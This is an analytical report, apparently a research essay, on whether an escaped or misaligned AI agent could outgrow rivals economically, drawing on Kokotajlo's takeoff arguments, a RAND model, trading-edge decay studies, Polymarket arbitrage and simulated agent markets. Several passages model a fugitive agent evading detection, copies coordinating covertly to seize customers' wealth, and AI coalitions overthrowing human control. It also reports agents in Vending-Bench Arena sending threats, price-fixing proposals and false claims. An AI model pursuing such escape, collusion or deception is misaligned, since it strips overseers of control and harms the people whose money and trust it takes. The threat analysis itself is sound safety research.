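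He thought a leader could maintain this secrecy. Speeding up research 10 to 100 times would not make leaks and spying that much more common, and investors had supported the AI company DeepMind through years of large losses. He imagined the leading companies going quiet and relying on investment while keeping their discoveries to themselves. In his scenario, the leader starts a year ahead and its lead shrinks to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of progress in the industrial era. But at a speedup of 10 to 100 times, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and the lower half of that range falls short of the 30 years he considered sufficient.

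Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 300 more ideas than its nearest rival, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The rival would need three years to reach the leader's present position. If general progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs less than four months. The leader is still 300 ideas ahead, but it would need a lead of 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

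Kokotajlo explained this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. The cars represent projects that keep all their discoveries private. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it's as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, so the distance between them grows slightly while the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

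When a commenter asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, Kokotajlo answered "maybe". Both matter for wealth, because the lead in ideas determines how much more the leader can earn each month, and the lead in time determines how many months that advantage lasts. If progress speeds up tenfold and the lead lasts a tenth as long, the leader needs about ten times the monthly growth advantage to gain the same share. It could get that only if earning and reinvesting also sped up, and building data centres and winning customers may not speed up as much as research.

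Kokotajlo kept part of the argument. He still thought that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common, and that one corporation would probably gain a decisive advantage if it were doing 30% of the important research when the acceleration began. He also pointed out that small organisations often gain control of much larger ones. His example was a corporation that is taken over by its own AI systems and then takes over the US government through lobbying and activism. An AI that took this route would need enough money to influence a government, which is far less than half of the world's wealth.

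### When income and capability reinforce each other

The car analogy leaves out what the leader does with its earnings. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, models a leader that can turn income into better technology. The model has two competing economies, called blocs, and tracks the gaps between them. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means equality. The technology gap *x* measures how good each side's AI is, *z* how widely each side uses it, *h* how much hardware each has, and *y* the difference in income. Leaving out the initial head start, the gaps change as follows:

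d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *β* min(*z*, *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = *bz* + *ρx* − *τ* max(*z* − *h*, 0)

d*h*/d*t* = *ch* + *μy*

The constants *b* and *c* are negative because rivals gradually catch up in use and in hardware, but *a* can have either sign. If *a* is −0.14, imitation alone halves the technology gap in about five years. If *a* is positive, better AI speeds up the work of improving AI, and the gap widens on its own. The remaining constants link the gaps to one another. Developers learn from wider use how to improve their systems (*β*), better systems attract wider use (*ρ*), and income pays for hardware (*μ*). The last term in the second equation limits use when hardware runs short.

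As long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps close if *a* + *b* is negative and *ab* is greater than *βρ*. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, *a* and *b* are both −0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1. The follower catches up because *ab* is 0.0625 and *βρ* is only 0.005. In another, *a* and *b* are both −0.2, and *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. There *ab* is 0.04 and *βρ* is 0.81, so the leader pulls away even though its technology leaks quickly.

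Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with constants drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of them, the gaps closed. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the leader pulled away slowly, and after 20 years its income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

The length of the head start had little effect on whether the gaps closed, but longer head starts made extreme gaps more common. Where capital adjusted quickly, a hundredfold gap developed in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a two-year head start.

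These proportions depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. He drew *a* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had self-reinforcing technology. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, 82 reached a hundredfold gap, or about one in eighteen. In nearly all of these, the leader had spent its income on hardware, which let it use more AI and learn more from using it. The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough estimate. It assumes, among other things, that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up survives imitation.

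A hundredfold gap would not be enough to take an agent from one millionth of all wealth to half. The agent would have to gain a hundredfold on the rest three times over, which would take 60 years at the average pace of these 20-year runs. It would take less time if the gap reinforced itself, and the runs with self-reinforcing technology reached a hundredfold gap in about ten years on average.

A single agent also differs from a bloc in ways that weaken some of the feedback loops. A bloc can spend its income on building data centres and chip factories, whereas an agent on the run rents its computing and may lose it at any time. The agent learns only from its own customers, while a bloc learns from millions of users. The model has one follower, but an agent may face many rivals who learn from one another. Sytsma also leaves out misalignment and loss of control, and assumes that AI can fully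 replace human labour. His simulations therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a misaligned agent is to pull ahead. They do show that its most important advantage would be the ability to use its skill to improve itself faster than rivals can copy the improvements.

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest package of measures restricted the leader's computing, slowed its research and limited its reinvestment. It succeeded in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing technology and 12% of cases with it. A government could cut a runaway agent off from its servers faster than one bloc can restrain another, provided it found the servers.

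### How much of a lead an agent would need

A lead in time translates roughly into a cost advantage. Sytsma cites an estimate that improvements in AI software are equivalent to doubling the available computing every six months. A system six months ahead in software would then need about half as much computing for the same result. This is only a rough guide to the cost of a job, because the estimate concerns progress in AI development, and the cost of running a finished model may fall at a different rate.

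The fugitive agent in the earlier price example paid $1.20 for computing that cost lawful firms $1.00. On this conversion, it would need a lead of about seven weeks to break even. A three-month lead would give it a return of about 18% on each job, and a six-month lead about 67%. It would keep these profits only if it improved as fast as the firms did.

An escaped model may struggle to outgrow other systems. It takes with it whatever its developer had discovered by then, but it no longer has the developer's laboratory. Unless it can pay for its own research, its lead shrinks as others progress, and the faster they progress, the faster it shrinks.

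The size of an agent's initial lead would depend on where it came from. An agent built on a model that anyone can download has no lead over other agents built on the same model. An unreleased model that escaped from a leading company might be ahead of every system on the market. Public comparisons can't measure that lead because they only cover models that outsiders can test. In their debate, Yudkowsky expected the most advanced AI to be a research prototype well ahead of any commercial product. If companies became more secretive, as Kokotajlo imagined, the gap between their private systems and public ones would widen.

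Such an agent would still have at least one close rival, since its developer would normally still have the original and could deploy it or train a better version. Other companies may also have unreleased systems. But competition would hold the escaped agent back only if somebody deployed a comparable system in the same markets, and a company that had just lost control of one copy might hesitate to release more.

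### Copies that act as one

One equally strong rival cuts a leader's profit far more than many weaker ones do, so the number of equally strong rivals matters. Counting agents may overstate that number, because thousands of capable agents in a market may all run on a few models, and copies of one model may not compete with one another.

In the earlier contest for a $1,000 prize, ten equally strong players expected $10 each, or $100 in total. If all ten are copies of one system and share a goal, they have no reason to spend money beating each other and can enter a single contestant instead. Against many ordinary rivals, that contestant expects about $444, more than four times what ten separate competitors would expect in total. Two copies selling the same service would likewise gain nothing by undercutting each other.

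Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares, and one divided by that sum gives an effective number of competitors. Suppose 100 agents divide a market equally, with 60 running on one model, 25 on a second and 15 on a third. The effective number of competitors is 100 if every agent acts for itself, but only about 2.2 if all copies of each model act together.

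Whether copies of a model count as one competitor or many depends on what they want and whether they can coordinate. Copies that do what their users ask have different aims, so two of them used by rival shops could compete with each other. But if training gave a model a misaligned goal, every copy has that goal, whoever runs it. The copies would still need to find one another and agree on what to do without alerting the people who pay for them. Different models may also share goals. In the comments on his review, Kokotajlo said he had in mind a scenario in which powerful AI systems form a new coalition and overthrow human control.

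Copies of a model that work for paying customers may control large sums, but the money belongs to the customers unless the copies divert it or somebody gives it to them. Suppose people let copies of one model manage 1% of the world's wealth, and the copies seized it for a common purpose and managed to keep it. If their wealth then grew 10% a month relative to everyone else's, they would hold half of all wealth in about four years, while a lone agent starting with a millionth would need about twelve. If their relative wealth doubled every month, they would need less than seven months.

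## How long trading edges last, and what secrecy adds

Computer programs have competed for the same trading profits for decades, and researchers have used market records to measure how quickly an edge shrinks once rivals know about it. The records also give some idea of how much longer an edge lasts when its owner keeps it secret.

### What publication costs

Academics sometimes discover that a public fact about a company, such as its recent share-price gains, predicts how its shares will do. They then publish the method, and anyone can trade on it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 such predictors from 80 studies. For each, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and sold borrowed shares in the fifth with the lowest, and they tracked its returns until 2013.

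The portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month over the periods covered by the original studies, which averaged about 27 years. Returns were 26% lower than that between the end of the data and publication, a gap that averaged 56 months, and 58% lower after publication.

Part of the 26% fall probably reflects luck in the original results. Researchers who test many patterns find some that worked only by chance, and these stop working in new data. Luck can't explain the further fall after publication, because a lucky pattern would already have failed. McLean and Pontiff attribute this further fall of 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern from the publication. They treat that figure as a minimum, since some traders had probably found the pattern or read a draft earlier.

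The difference is a rough estimate of what secrecy is worth. A trader who had privately found a typical predictor would have earned about 0.43% a month while few others knew of it, and about 0.25% after it was published. Publication therefore removed about 43% of the return that was left. Over ten years, $1 million would have grown to $1.68 million at the higher rate and $1.34 million at the lower one.

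Several other findings support the view that rivals caused the fall in returns. After publication, trading in the relevant shares increased, and short sellers focused more on shares that were overpriced according to the predictors. Returns held up better where shares were hard to trade or risky to hold, which would discourage rivals. The fall remained about as large after McLean and Pontiff allowed for a general decline in such returns over time.

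Returns stayed at their pre-publication level for about two years after a study appeared and then dropped further in the third and fourth years, although the estimates for single years are imprecise. AI agents could read a new paper and test its method on the day it came out, so with them returns might drop within days.

A follow-up, *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, measured the fall in the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that on cash divided by the volatility of its returns. Each year, newly published strategies lost five percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than those published the year before. More money going into published strategies would produce this trend, but so would researchers testing more patterns and publishing more flukes. The follow-up also found evidence of the second cause, so faster competition can't explain the whole trend.

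### Races that a few firms win

Some edges survive even though everyone knows about them. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of American shares and a fund that tracks the same index. The two prices move together over an hour, but over a thousandth of a second their changes had a median correlation of only 0.0073 in 2011, according to an earlier draft of the paper. When the futures price moves, a fast enough trader can still buy or sell the fund at its old price.

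According to a Richmond Fed summary of the study, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but profitability stayed constant. A firm that needed 50 milliseconds to react could have caught the typical opportunity in 2005 but would have missed it in 2011. Competition took away that firm's income without reducing the amount available to faster firms.

Researchers studying who wins such races also need to see who loses them, but ordinary market data leave out failed orders. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for the 350 largest British companies. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. In these records, a race appears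 as several firms trying to trade at an outdated price, or to cancel an order at that price, within a fraction of a millisecond, with some succeeding and others failing.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A race was worth only about £2 on average, but races accounted for 22% of trading in these shares by value. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Budish and colleagues had earlier estimated that the S&P 500 trade alone was worth about $75 million a year.

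Six firms won 82% of the races in FTSE 100 shares, and the most successful of them won 21%. If the races it won were of average value, it took about £22,000 a day from these shares, out of a total of about £106,000 for all firms.

An average return across all entrants would hide this pattern. A new firm that was slightly too slow would earn almost nothing, and an observer might conclude that competition had removed the profit even though the leaders were still collecting it. The sceptics therefore need evidence about how much the best-placed agent earns.

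How much the leaders kept is less clear. The £2 per race is before the cost of competing, which includes microwave links, specialised chips and space beside the exchange's computers. The top firm was also the first loser in another 18% of races, and the second most successful firm lost more races than it won. In the contest models described earlier, rivals this close would spend much of the prize trying to beat one another. Nine weeks of data also can't show whether the same firms stayed ahead for years.

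An AI agent's general intelligence would help little during a race, because a language model takes far longer than a hundred-thousandth of a second to produce a word. The agent could help design faster equipment, but it would then have to buy the equipment and get an exchange to install it, which is much harder for a fugitive agent than for an established trading firm. If it traded without such equipment, faster firms would profit at its expense. Aquilina and colleagues estimate this cost at about 0.005% of the money traded, or $50 on a $1 million trade, so it would not stop an agent with a good strategy that doesn't depend on speed.

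### Trading on a language model's reading of the news

Language models that could interpret company news made a slower strategy possible. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked GPT-4 whether each of about 159,000 headlines was good or bad for the company's share price. The headlines were about 4,123 American companies and dated from October 2021 to May 2024. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have memorised what happened next.

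GPT-4 usually identified the direction of the market's first reaction, but that reaction was over before anyone reading the headline could trade. Traders could still profit afterwards because prices tended to keep moving the same way for another day or two. A strategy of buying companies with good overnight news and shorting those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. Its Sharpe ratio over the whole period was 2.97, compared with 1.66 with the weaker GPT-3.5.

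Lopez-Lira and Tang explain these results with a model in which adoption erodes the profit, because traders who act on the same valuation immediately push the price towards it. The strategy's performance did decline over the period. The table's last column gives an approximate standard error, calculated from the length of each period.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
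| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The decline is weaker evidence of competition than it looks. The study used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so probably nobody outside its developer was trading on its readings in 2022, when the ratio had already fallen by almost half. The fall from 2023 to 2024 came when such models were spreading, but it is well within the margin of error. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence suggestive. In i3 Invest's interview *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira said the basic version of the strategy had probably already stopped working, though it might do better in less efficient markets.

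Trading costs limited the profit even before rivals did. The portfolio replaced nearly all its holdings every day. Without costs, it returned about 700% over the whole period. If buying and later selling a share cost 0.1% of its value, the portfolio still more than doubled its money, but at 0.2% it was unprofitable. Large orders raise this cost because they push prices against the trader. An agent could therefore earn a much higher rate of return from such a strategy with $10,000 than with $1 billion.

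Returns also depended on the kind of news. Prices adjusted almost at once to earnings reports and clinical trial results, and GPT-4's readings of them predicted no further movement. Prices adjusted more slowly to reports of executives trading their own company's shares, and GPT-4 had a clear advantage over GPT-3.5 on these reports. An agent with a more capable model than its rivals would therefore have its best chance of profiting from information that the rivals' models misread.

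### Arbitrage on a public ledger

Prediction markets are newer, and AI agents can join them easily. On Polymarket, the prediction market that researchers have studied most closely, people trade shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens. Polymarket settles trades on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read.

Suppose Yes shares on the three candidates in an election cost 40, 35 and 22 cents. One of the three must win, so a trader who buys all three shares pays 97 cents and receives $1, but has to wait for the result to collect the three-cent profit. Since November 2023, Polymarket has had a converter that makes some trades of this kind much faster. A No share on one candidate and a No share on another together pay the same as $1 plus a Yes share on the third, and the converter swaps one for the other immediately. The trader can then use the same money again.

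*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) reconstructs such trades from 259 million transactions in events listed up to the end of 2025, along with some older records. It estimates total profits of $1.12 million, 97% of which came through the converter. The ten most profitable addresses (the accounts visible on the ledger) took about 75% of the converter profit. One person can control several addresses, so the true concentration may be higher.

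The median conversion earned about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and about 8 cents by early 2026. Loss-making conversions also became more common. The invented agent from the start of the report would need 37,500 conversions a month at 8 cents each to cover its $3,000 bill. Gebele and colleagues consider the decline consistent with growing competition but note that the mix of markets and the volume of trading also changed.

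Even the winners did not make very much. Ten addresses shared 75% of $1.09 million, averaging about $81,000 each over roughly two years, slightly more than the $72,000 it would cost to run one copy of the invented agent for that long. Like the fast firms in London, the ten took most of the money and left other entrants very little, but the total was far too small to make anyone powerful.

The earlier *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri, Kiffer and colleagues, 2025) put the profit from arbitrage on Polymarket at about $40 million. For the same twelve months, from April 2024, Gebele and colleagues found $291,424. Part of the gap comes from how the two studies defined arbitrage. Gebele and colleagues counted a conversion only if the trader had bought the shares within about ten seconds of it, whereas Saguillo and colleagues grouped trades made up to about half an hour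 apart, during which prices could change. The higher figure also includes about $10.6 million from buying or selling matching Yes and No shares in the same market. Gebele and colleagues left this out because the two kinds of share trade in a single order book, so most apparent differences between their prices come from faulty data.

The lower figure is the better estimate of riskless profit from trades that clearly used one of these two methods, but it probably misses some slower arbitrage, including trades that link related events. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, looked for arbitrage in basketball betting using records of the orders available at each moment, and Gebele and colleagues report that only a few of the same-market gaps they found were usable.

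The price gaps varied widely in how long they lasted. In hours sampled from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 profitable gaps in the direction where no converter existed and only 36 in the direction where one did. Among the gaps they could time exactly, the median lasted 16 seconds without a converter and 8 seconds with one, though the second figure is based on only five gaps. Another 366 gaps stayed open for at least 50 minutes. A gap may last a long time only because the profit is too small to justify locking up money until the event is over. Under the trading system Polymarket used before late 2022, some gaps lasted more than a day, but the two periods differ in too many ways to show how much competition shortened the gaps.

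New rivals can enter easily. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a researcher who studies rivers and had never traded before describes building an automated system for prediction markets with an AI coding tool. He expects his edge to disappear, and he repeats a report that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable accounts are bots. Ordinary investors are also adopting agents. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 customers of the American broker Robinhood had opened accounts for trading agents by late September 2026. That count measures only entry, and most of the new agents may be poor traders.

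### Many small secrets

The best-known example of a lasting secret edge is the Medallion fund, run by the American trading firm Renaissance Technologies. The fund has earned exceptional returns over several decades, and the firm has not published its methods. This shows that secrecy can protect an edge from well-funded and highly skilled rivals.

Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the firm, hinted at how it makes money in a remark quoted by Aquilina and colleagues: "We're right 50.75 percent of the time." To see how this could be enough, suppose a trader makes bets that each win or lose $1. A trader who is right 50.75% of the time gains an average of 1.5 cents a bet. After 1,000 bets, the trader expects to be $15 ahead but still has about a one in three chance of having lost money. After a million bets, the expected gain is $15,000, and the actual result will usually be within $2,000 of that.

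An edge like this is also hard to detect from outside. A rival who watched 1,000 of the trades could not tell them from coin flips. The rival would need to watch about 18,000 before the gain was two standard deviations above what luck would produce. Even then, the rival would know that the method worked without knowing what it was.

Combining many weak edges makes each one less important. McLean and Pontiff found that the returns on their 97 portfolios were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.033. If all 97 were equally volatile, a trader who divided money equally among them would face about a fifth of the volatility of a single one. If a rival discovered the edge behind one portfolio, the trader would lose about 1% of the total return. A fund could therefore last for decades on shorter-lived secrets, as long as it found new ones fast enough.

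The same numbers give a rough idea of how much secrecy adds to growth. Holding all 97 predictors is less risky than holding one, so a trader could borrow to invest more until the risk matched that of a single predictor's portfolio. Ignoring trading and borrowing costs, this would earn about 2.1% a month with secret predictors and 1.2% with public ones. At those rates, a trader with the secret predictors would take about 65 years to grow a thousand times richer relative to one with the public predictors. Better secrets would shorten this, but Medallion's success does not imply that a hidden edge can keep compounding. A fund that started with $1 billion and reinvested everything at 40% a year would have about $24 trillion after 30 years, but Renaissance has limited Medallion's size and paid out much of its profit. Secrecy keeps rivals from copying a trade, but a trader's own large orders still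 move the price.

Medallion is also unrepresentative, because people know about it only as a result of its success. Nobody has a list of the trading secrets that leaked or stopped working within a few months.

### How edges leak

Rivals can learn about an edge by watching the trades that use it, though how much they can see depends on the market. Aquilina and colleagues had to use a British regulator's legal powers to get the London records, which identify the firm behind each message. Gebele and colleagues could reconstruct the purchases, conversions and sales of every Polymarket address from the ledger and other available records. A rival agent could do the same as the trades came in.

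A fugitive agent would probably find it easier to trade on a blockchain, where it may not have to prove its identity, than through a regulated broker. But its methods would be easiest to copy there. It could spread its trades across many addresses so that none looked unusually successful, but each trade would remain visible. Large profits also attract attention. Gebele and colleagues noticed three addresses that appeared to earn $381,748 in seven minutes in December 2025, and left them out of their main estimate because the trades looked more like coordinated transfers than normal arbitrage.

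People who know a secret trading method can take it to a competitor or start a rival firm. An AI agent faces less of this risk because its copies don't leave for other jobs, but its method can still leak in other ways. If the agent uses a commercial model, the company that runs the model may be able to read its instructions and reasoning. If it runs its own copy on a rented server, someone who breaks into the server could take the model, its notes and its trading records together, whereas a departing employee remembers only part of a firm's methods. Running more copies also gives attackers more targets. If each of 1,000 copies holds the whole method and independently has a 0.1% chance of being hacked in a month, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them leaks it that month. The agent could lower the risk by giving each copy only part of the method.

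Secrecy can't protect an edge from a rival who discovers it independently. Suppose each rival has a 1% chance of finding a given edge in any month. On average, a single rival would take 100 months to find it, the first of ten rivals would take about ten months, and the first of a hundred would take about a month and a half. An edge that earns an extra 10% a month would multiply its owner's relative wealth by about 2.6 in ten months, but by only 1.15 in a month and a half.

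These figures assume that rivals search independently, which is unlikely if they all run the same model. Lopez-Lira and Tang set GPT-4 to choose its most probable answer every time so that others could reproduce their results. Two traders who used the same settings and headlines would get nearly identical lists of shares to buy. Agents with the same model and data are likely to notice the same patterns, so an edge that one finds easily is probably easy for the others to find too. If each rival's monthly chance of finding the edge were 20% instead of 1%, ten rivals would need little more than a month. A rival could even give its own copy of the model the same market data and ask what it would trade.

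Agents that share a model can still know different things. If one agent collects private data or spends $1 million on computing for a search, a rival cannot get the same results just by asking the model the same question. The rival has to pay for a similar search, and Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that it will do so only if it expects the profit to cover the cost. Secrecy therefore protects expensive discoveries better than cheap ones, which favours the agents with the most money to spend on research.

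An agent built on an unreleased model would be harder to imitate because outsiders could not run the same searches as well. Its developer normally could match those searches, and would have the best chance of working out what the agent was trading on.

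## Simulated markets in which AI agents compete

Market records show what a trader earned among its rivals but not what it would have earned without them. A simulation can show both, because researchers can run the same year with and without the rivals. They can also replace one rival with a stronger one and keep everything else the same.

### A vending business, alone and among rivals

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on business tasks, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending-machine business for a year. Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, usually puts four of these businesses at one location, where they share the same customers. Each agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and drops out if it fails to pay for ten days in a row. It buys stock from outside suppliers and sets its own prices. It can see its rivals' prices and stock,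 email rivals privately, and send them money or goods. Andon Labs instructs each agent to run its business profitably, without mentioning honesty or price-fixing.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) compared how twelve models did alone and against rivals in the Arena. The models made an average profit of $3,076 alone and $1,447 in competition, or 53% less. Nine of the twelve earned less in competition and three earned slightly more. If competition made no difference, a shift this lopsided would occur only about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). The models took about 5.7 actions per simulated day in both settings.

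The lower figure is still a return of almost 290% on the starting capital. An agent with $5 million could not expect the same return, because one location has a limited number of customers.

Profit per agent can fall because agents share customers or because they cut prices, and the two causes have different implications for the sceptics' argument. Suppose a lone machine sells 100 drinks a day at $2.50 each. Each drink costs $1.50, so the machine makes $100 a day. If four machines share those customers and keep the same price, each sells 25 drinks and makes $25. If they also cut the price to $1.70 without attracting new customers, each makes $5. Their total profit stays at $100 if they only share customers, but falls to $20 if they also cut the price. Four copies of one system with a common goal would therefore together lose nothing by sharing customers.

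Li and colleagues do not separate these effects, and the averages are hard to interpret. Four agents that each earned $1,447 would make $5,788 between them, nearly twice what one agent earned alone. Four mediocre sellers may have served more of the available customers than one did, which would hide the effect of any price cutting. Epoch AI reports an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2, a version of the solo test with dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. If the solo runs offered a similar amount, the average model collected about 5% of it, leaving plenty for other sellers. Comparing the prices that agents charged in the two settings would help show whether competition lowered them.

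The strongest models' results fell the most under competition. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 dropped behind their solo results early, and the gap grew over the year. Smaller models such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well as they had alone, or slightly better. This pattern fits the idea that rivals erode a leader's profits, but it also has more mundane explanations. A model that barely breaks even alone has little to lose. Some of the best solo results were probably lucky, and that luck would not carry over to a second setting.

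A strong model can keep its lead even when its profit falls sharply. If one agent's profit drops from $8,000 to $4,000 and another's stays at $500, the first still earns eight times as much. Relative growth depends on which agent earned most within the same simulation, and comparing solo and Arena profits does not measure that.

### Misconduct and capability

Li and colleagues mainly studied what the agents wrote to one another. They collected 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years with 13 models, and had a language model label each one. They called an email misaligned if it contained a threat, a manipulation attempt, a proposal to coordinate retail prices, or a factual claim that the simulator's records contradicted, which could include an honest mistake.

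By this standard, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned. They appeared in every simulation, and about three-quarters of the agents sent at least one. With judges from two other model families, the rate was 11.5% and 10.4%. These rates may all be too low, since each judge caught only 57% of the misaligned emails in a small sample that one of the researchers labelled by hand.

About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, mostly about supposed payments or deliveries. It is unclear how many of these claims were lies. The main judge found no confirmed intent to deceive in the reasoning summaries behind 131 of them. But for 73% of the false claims about payments, the agent had checked its bank records within the previous simulated day.

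Stronger models were about as likely to misbehave as weaker ones. The correlation between a model's solo profit rank and its rate of misaligned emails was −0.07, but with only twelve models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Strong models also did not single out weak ones. Individual models' rates ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, and they varied more among models from the same company than between company averages.

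Circumstances were a better predictor of misaligned emails. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a rival had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Low stock raised the odds by a factor of 1.58, although this link was weaker with the other judges. The odds fell by about 10% with each simulated month.

These findings give little support to the idea that willingness to deceive would distinguish one agent from its rivals. If weak and strong models deceive about equally often, and deception provokes more deception, a deceptive agent would face rivals that also deceive. Li and colleagues did not test whether the agents that misled others earned more, and they did not attribute the fall in profits to misconduct.

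The agents were also unreliable trading partners. They kept only 31.5% of the promises of money or goods they made in ordinary emails. They kept 56.9% of such promises in misaligned emails, but made only 58 of them. An agent trying to grow by trading with others would have to allow for many broken promises.

### Bidding for freelance jobs

In AI-Work, a simulated freelance platform by Chiu and colleagues, agents compete directly for work. In each round, an agent either trains to improve a skill or bids on up to five jobs, ranked by preference. Every job has a posted budget. Agents can see each other's reputations but not each other's skills or current bids.

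The platform offers each job to the bidder that ranks highest on reputation and price. An agent that receives more than three offers keeps the three jobs it prefers, and the platform offers the rest to the next bidders in line. In the main experiments, the quality of an agent's work affects only its reputation, not its pay, which is always its full bid.

Reputations change quickly in the standard settings, where each new result halves the weight of all earlier ones. A newcomer that starts with a score of 0.5 out of 1 reaches 0.75 after one perfect job. Real customers usually want a longer record, so the simulation probably understates how hard it is to enter a market.

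Prices fell whether or not the platform revealed the previous round's winning bids, but they fell about twice as far when it did. Across ten versions of the platform's rules, the average winning bid fell from 84% of the posted budget in the first ten rounds to 61% in the last ten when prices were public, and from 82% to 71% when they were secret. The effect on training was less consistent, since agents trained less under public prices in only about half of the versions.

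If the invented freelance agent's pay of $4,000 a month fell by about 14%, the proportion by which 61% is lower than 71%, the agent would earn about $3,440 a month, and its return would fall from 33% to about 15%. AI-Work can't show whether prices would keep falling until they reached cost, because its agents pay nothing for computing.

This omission also makes the market leader look better than it should. GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download, took the largest share of income in a market of eight language models and two simple programs. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the posted budget, compared with averages of 73% to 87% for the other language models. It earned $727 over 100 rounds and GPT-5 earned $703, but the margins of error overlap widely.

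GPT-OSS-120B had to do roughly 40% more work for that income. If the computing for each job had cost half the job's posted budget, GPT-OSS-120B would have kept about $65 and GPT-5 about $230. Underbidding can therefore win market share without producing much money to reinvest.

Agents running on the same model did not always earn the same amount. Chiu and colleagues gave some copies of GPT-5 a prompt that told them to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan several rounds ahead. Each of these copies took 14.3% of the market without bidding unusually low, while copies with standard prompts took under 10% each. The prompt gave them an advantage over equally capable agents, but a rival could copy it by changing a few hundred words of instructions.

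Bargaining skill did not affect the Gini coefficients given earlier (0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64), because those agents chose at random. When Chiu and colleagues raised the limit from one job at a time to eight, concentration increased sharply if there were few types of job and much less if there were many.

The language-model market was far more equal, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.20 calculated from the average shares. But the platform offered up to 16 jobs a round and let no agent take more than three, so no agent could do much more than a fifth of the work. The leader's share was 15%, not far below that limit. A system that can run as many copies as it has customers would face no such limit if its copies could all share one reputation.

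### One capable seller against fixed rivals

It is easiest to see how much more a more capable agent earns when every agent faces the same opposition. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sets up this comparison with a benchmark called Bazaar, in which a language model competes with three scripted sellers for 24 customers over about 79 rounds. In each round, the model offers every customer a product with three adjustable features, at a price it chooses. Each customer buys the offer that gives the most value for money. The model never sees what customers want and has to infer it from which offers win. Partway through, half the customers change their tastes without warning.

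The scripted sellers always offer the same product and adjust only their prices. After winning a customer, a seller raises its price to that customer by between $0.50 and $1.50. After losing, it lowers the price by an average of half that amount, but never to less than $1 above cost.

Ahmed and colleagues tested 21 combinations of model and reasoning effort. The most profitable earned eleven times as much as the least profitable. The table shows some of the results and those of Thompson sampling, a simple statistical method that learns only from wins and losses.

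| Seller | Auctions won | Profit per win | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | 67.8% | $2.39 | $2,976 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 77.9% | $1.83 | $2,614 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 76.0% | $1.38 | $1,936 |
| Thompson sampling | 66.4% | $1.17 | $1,426 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 61.7% | $0.72 | $821 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 36.2% | $0.40 | $266 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came first because it charged more, although Gemini 3.1 Pro won more customers. Across the models, total profit had a correlation of 0.99 with profit per win.

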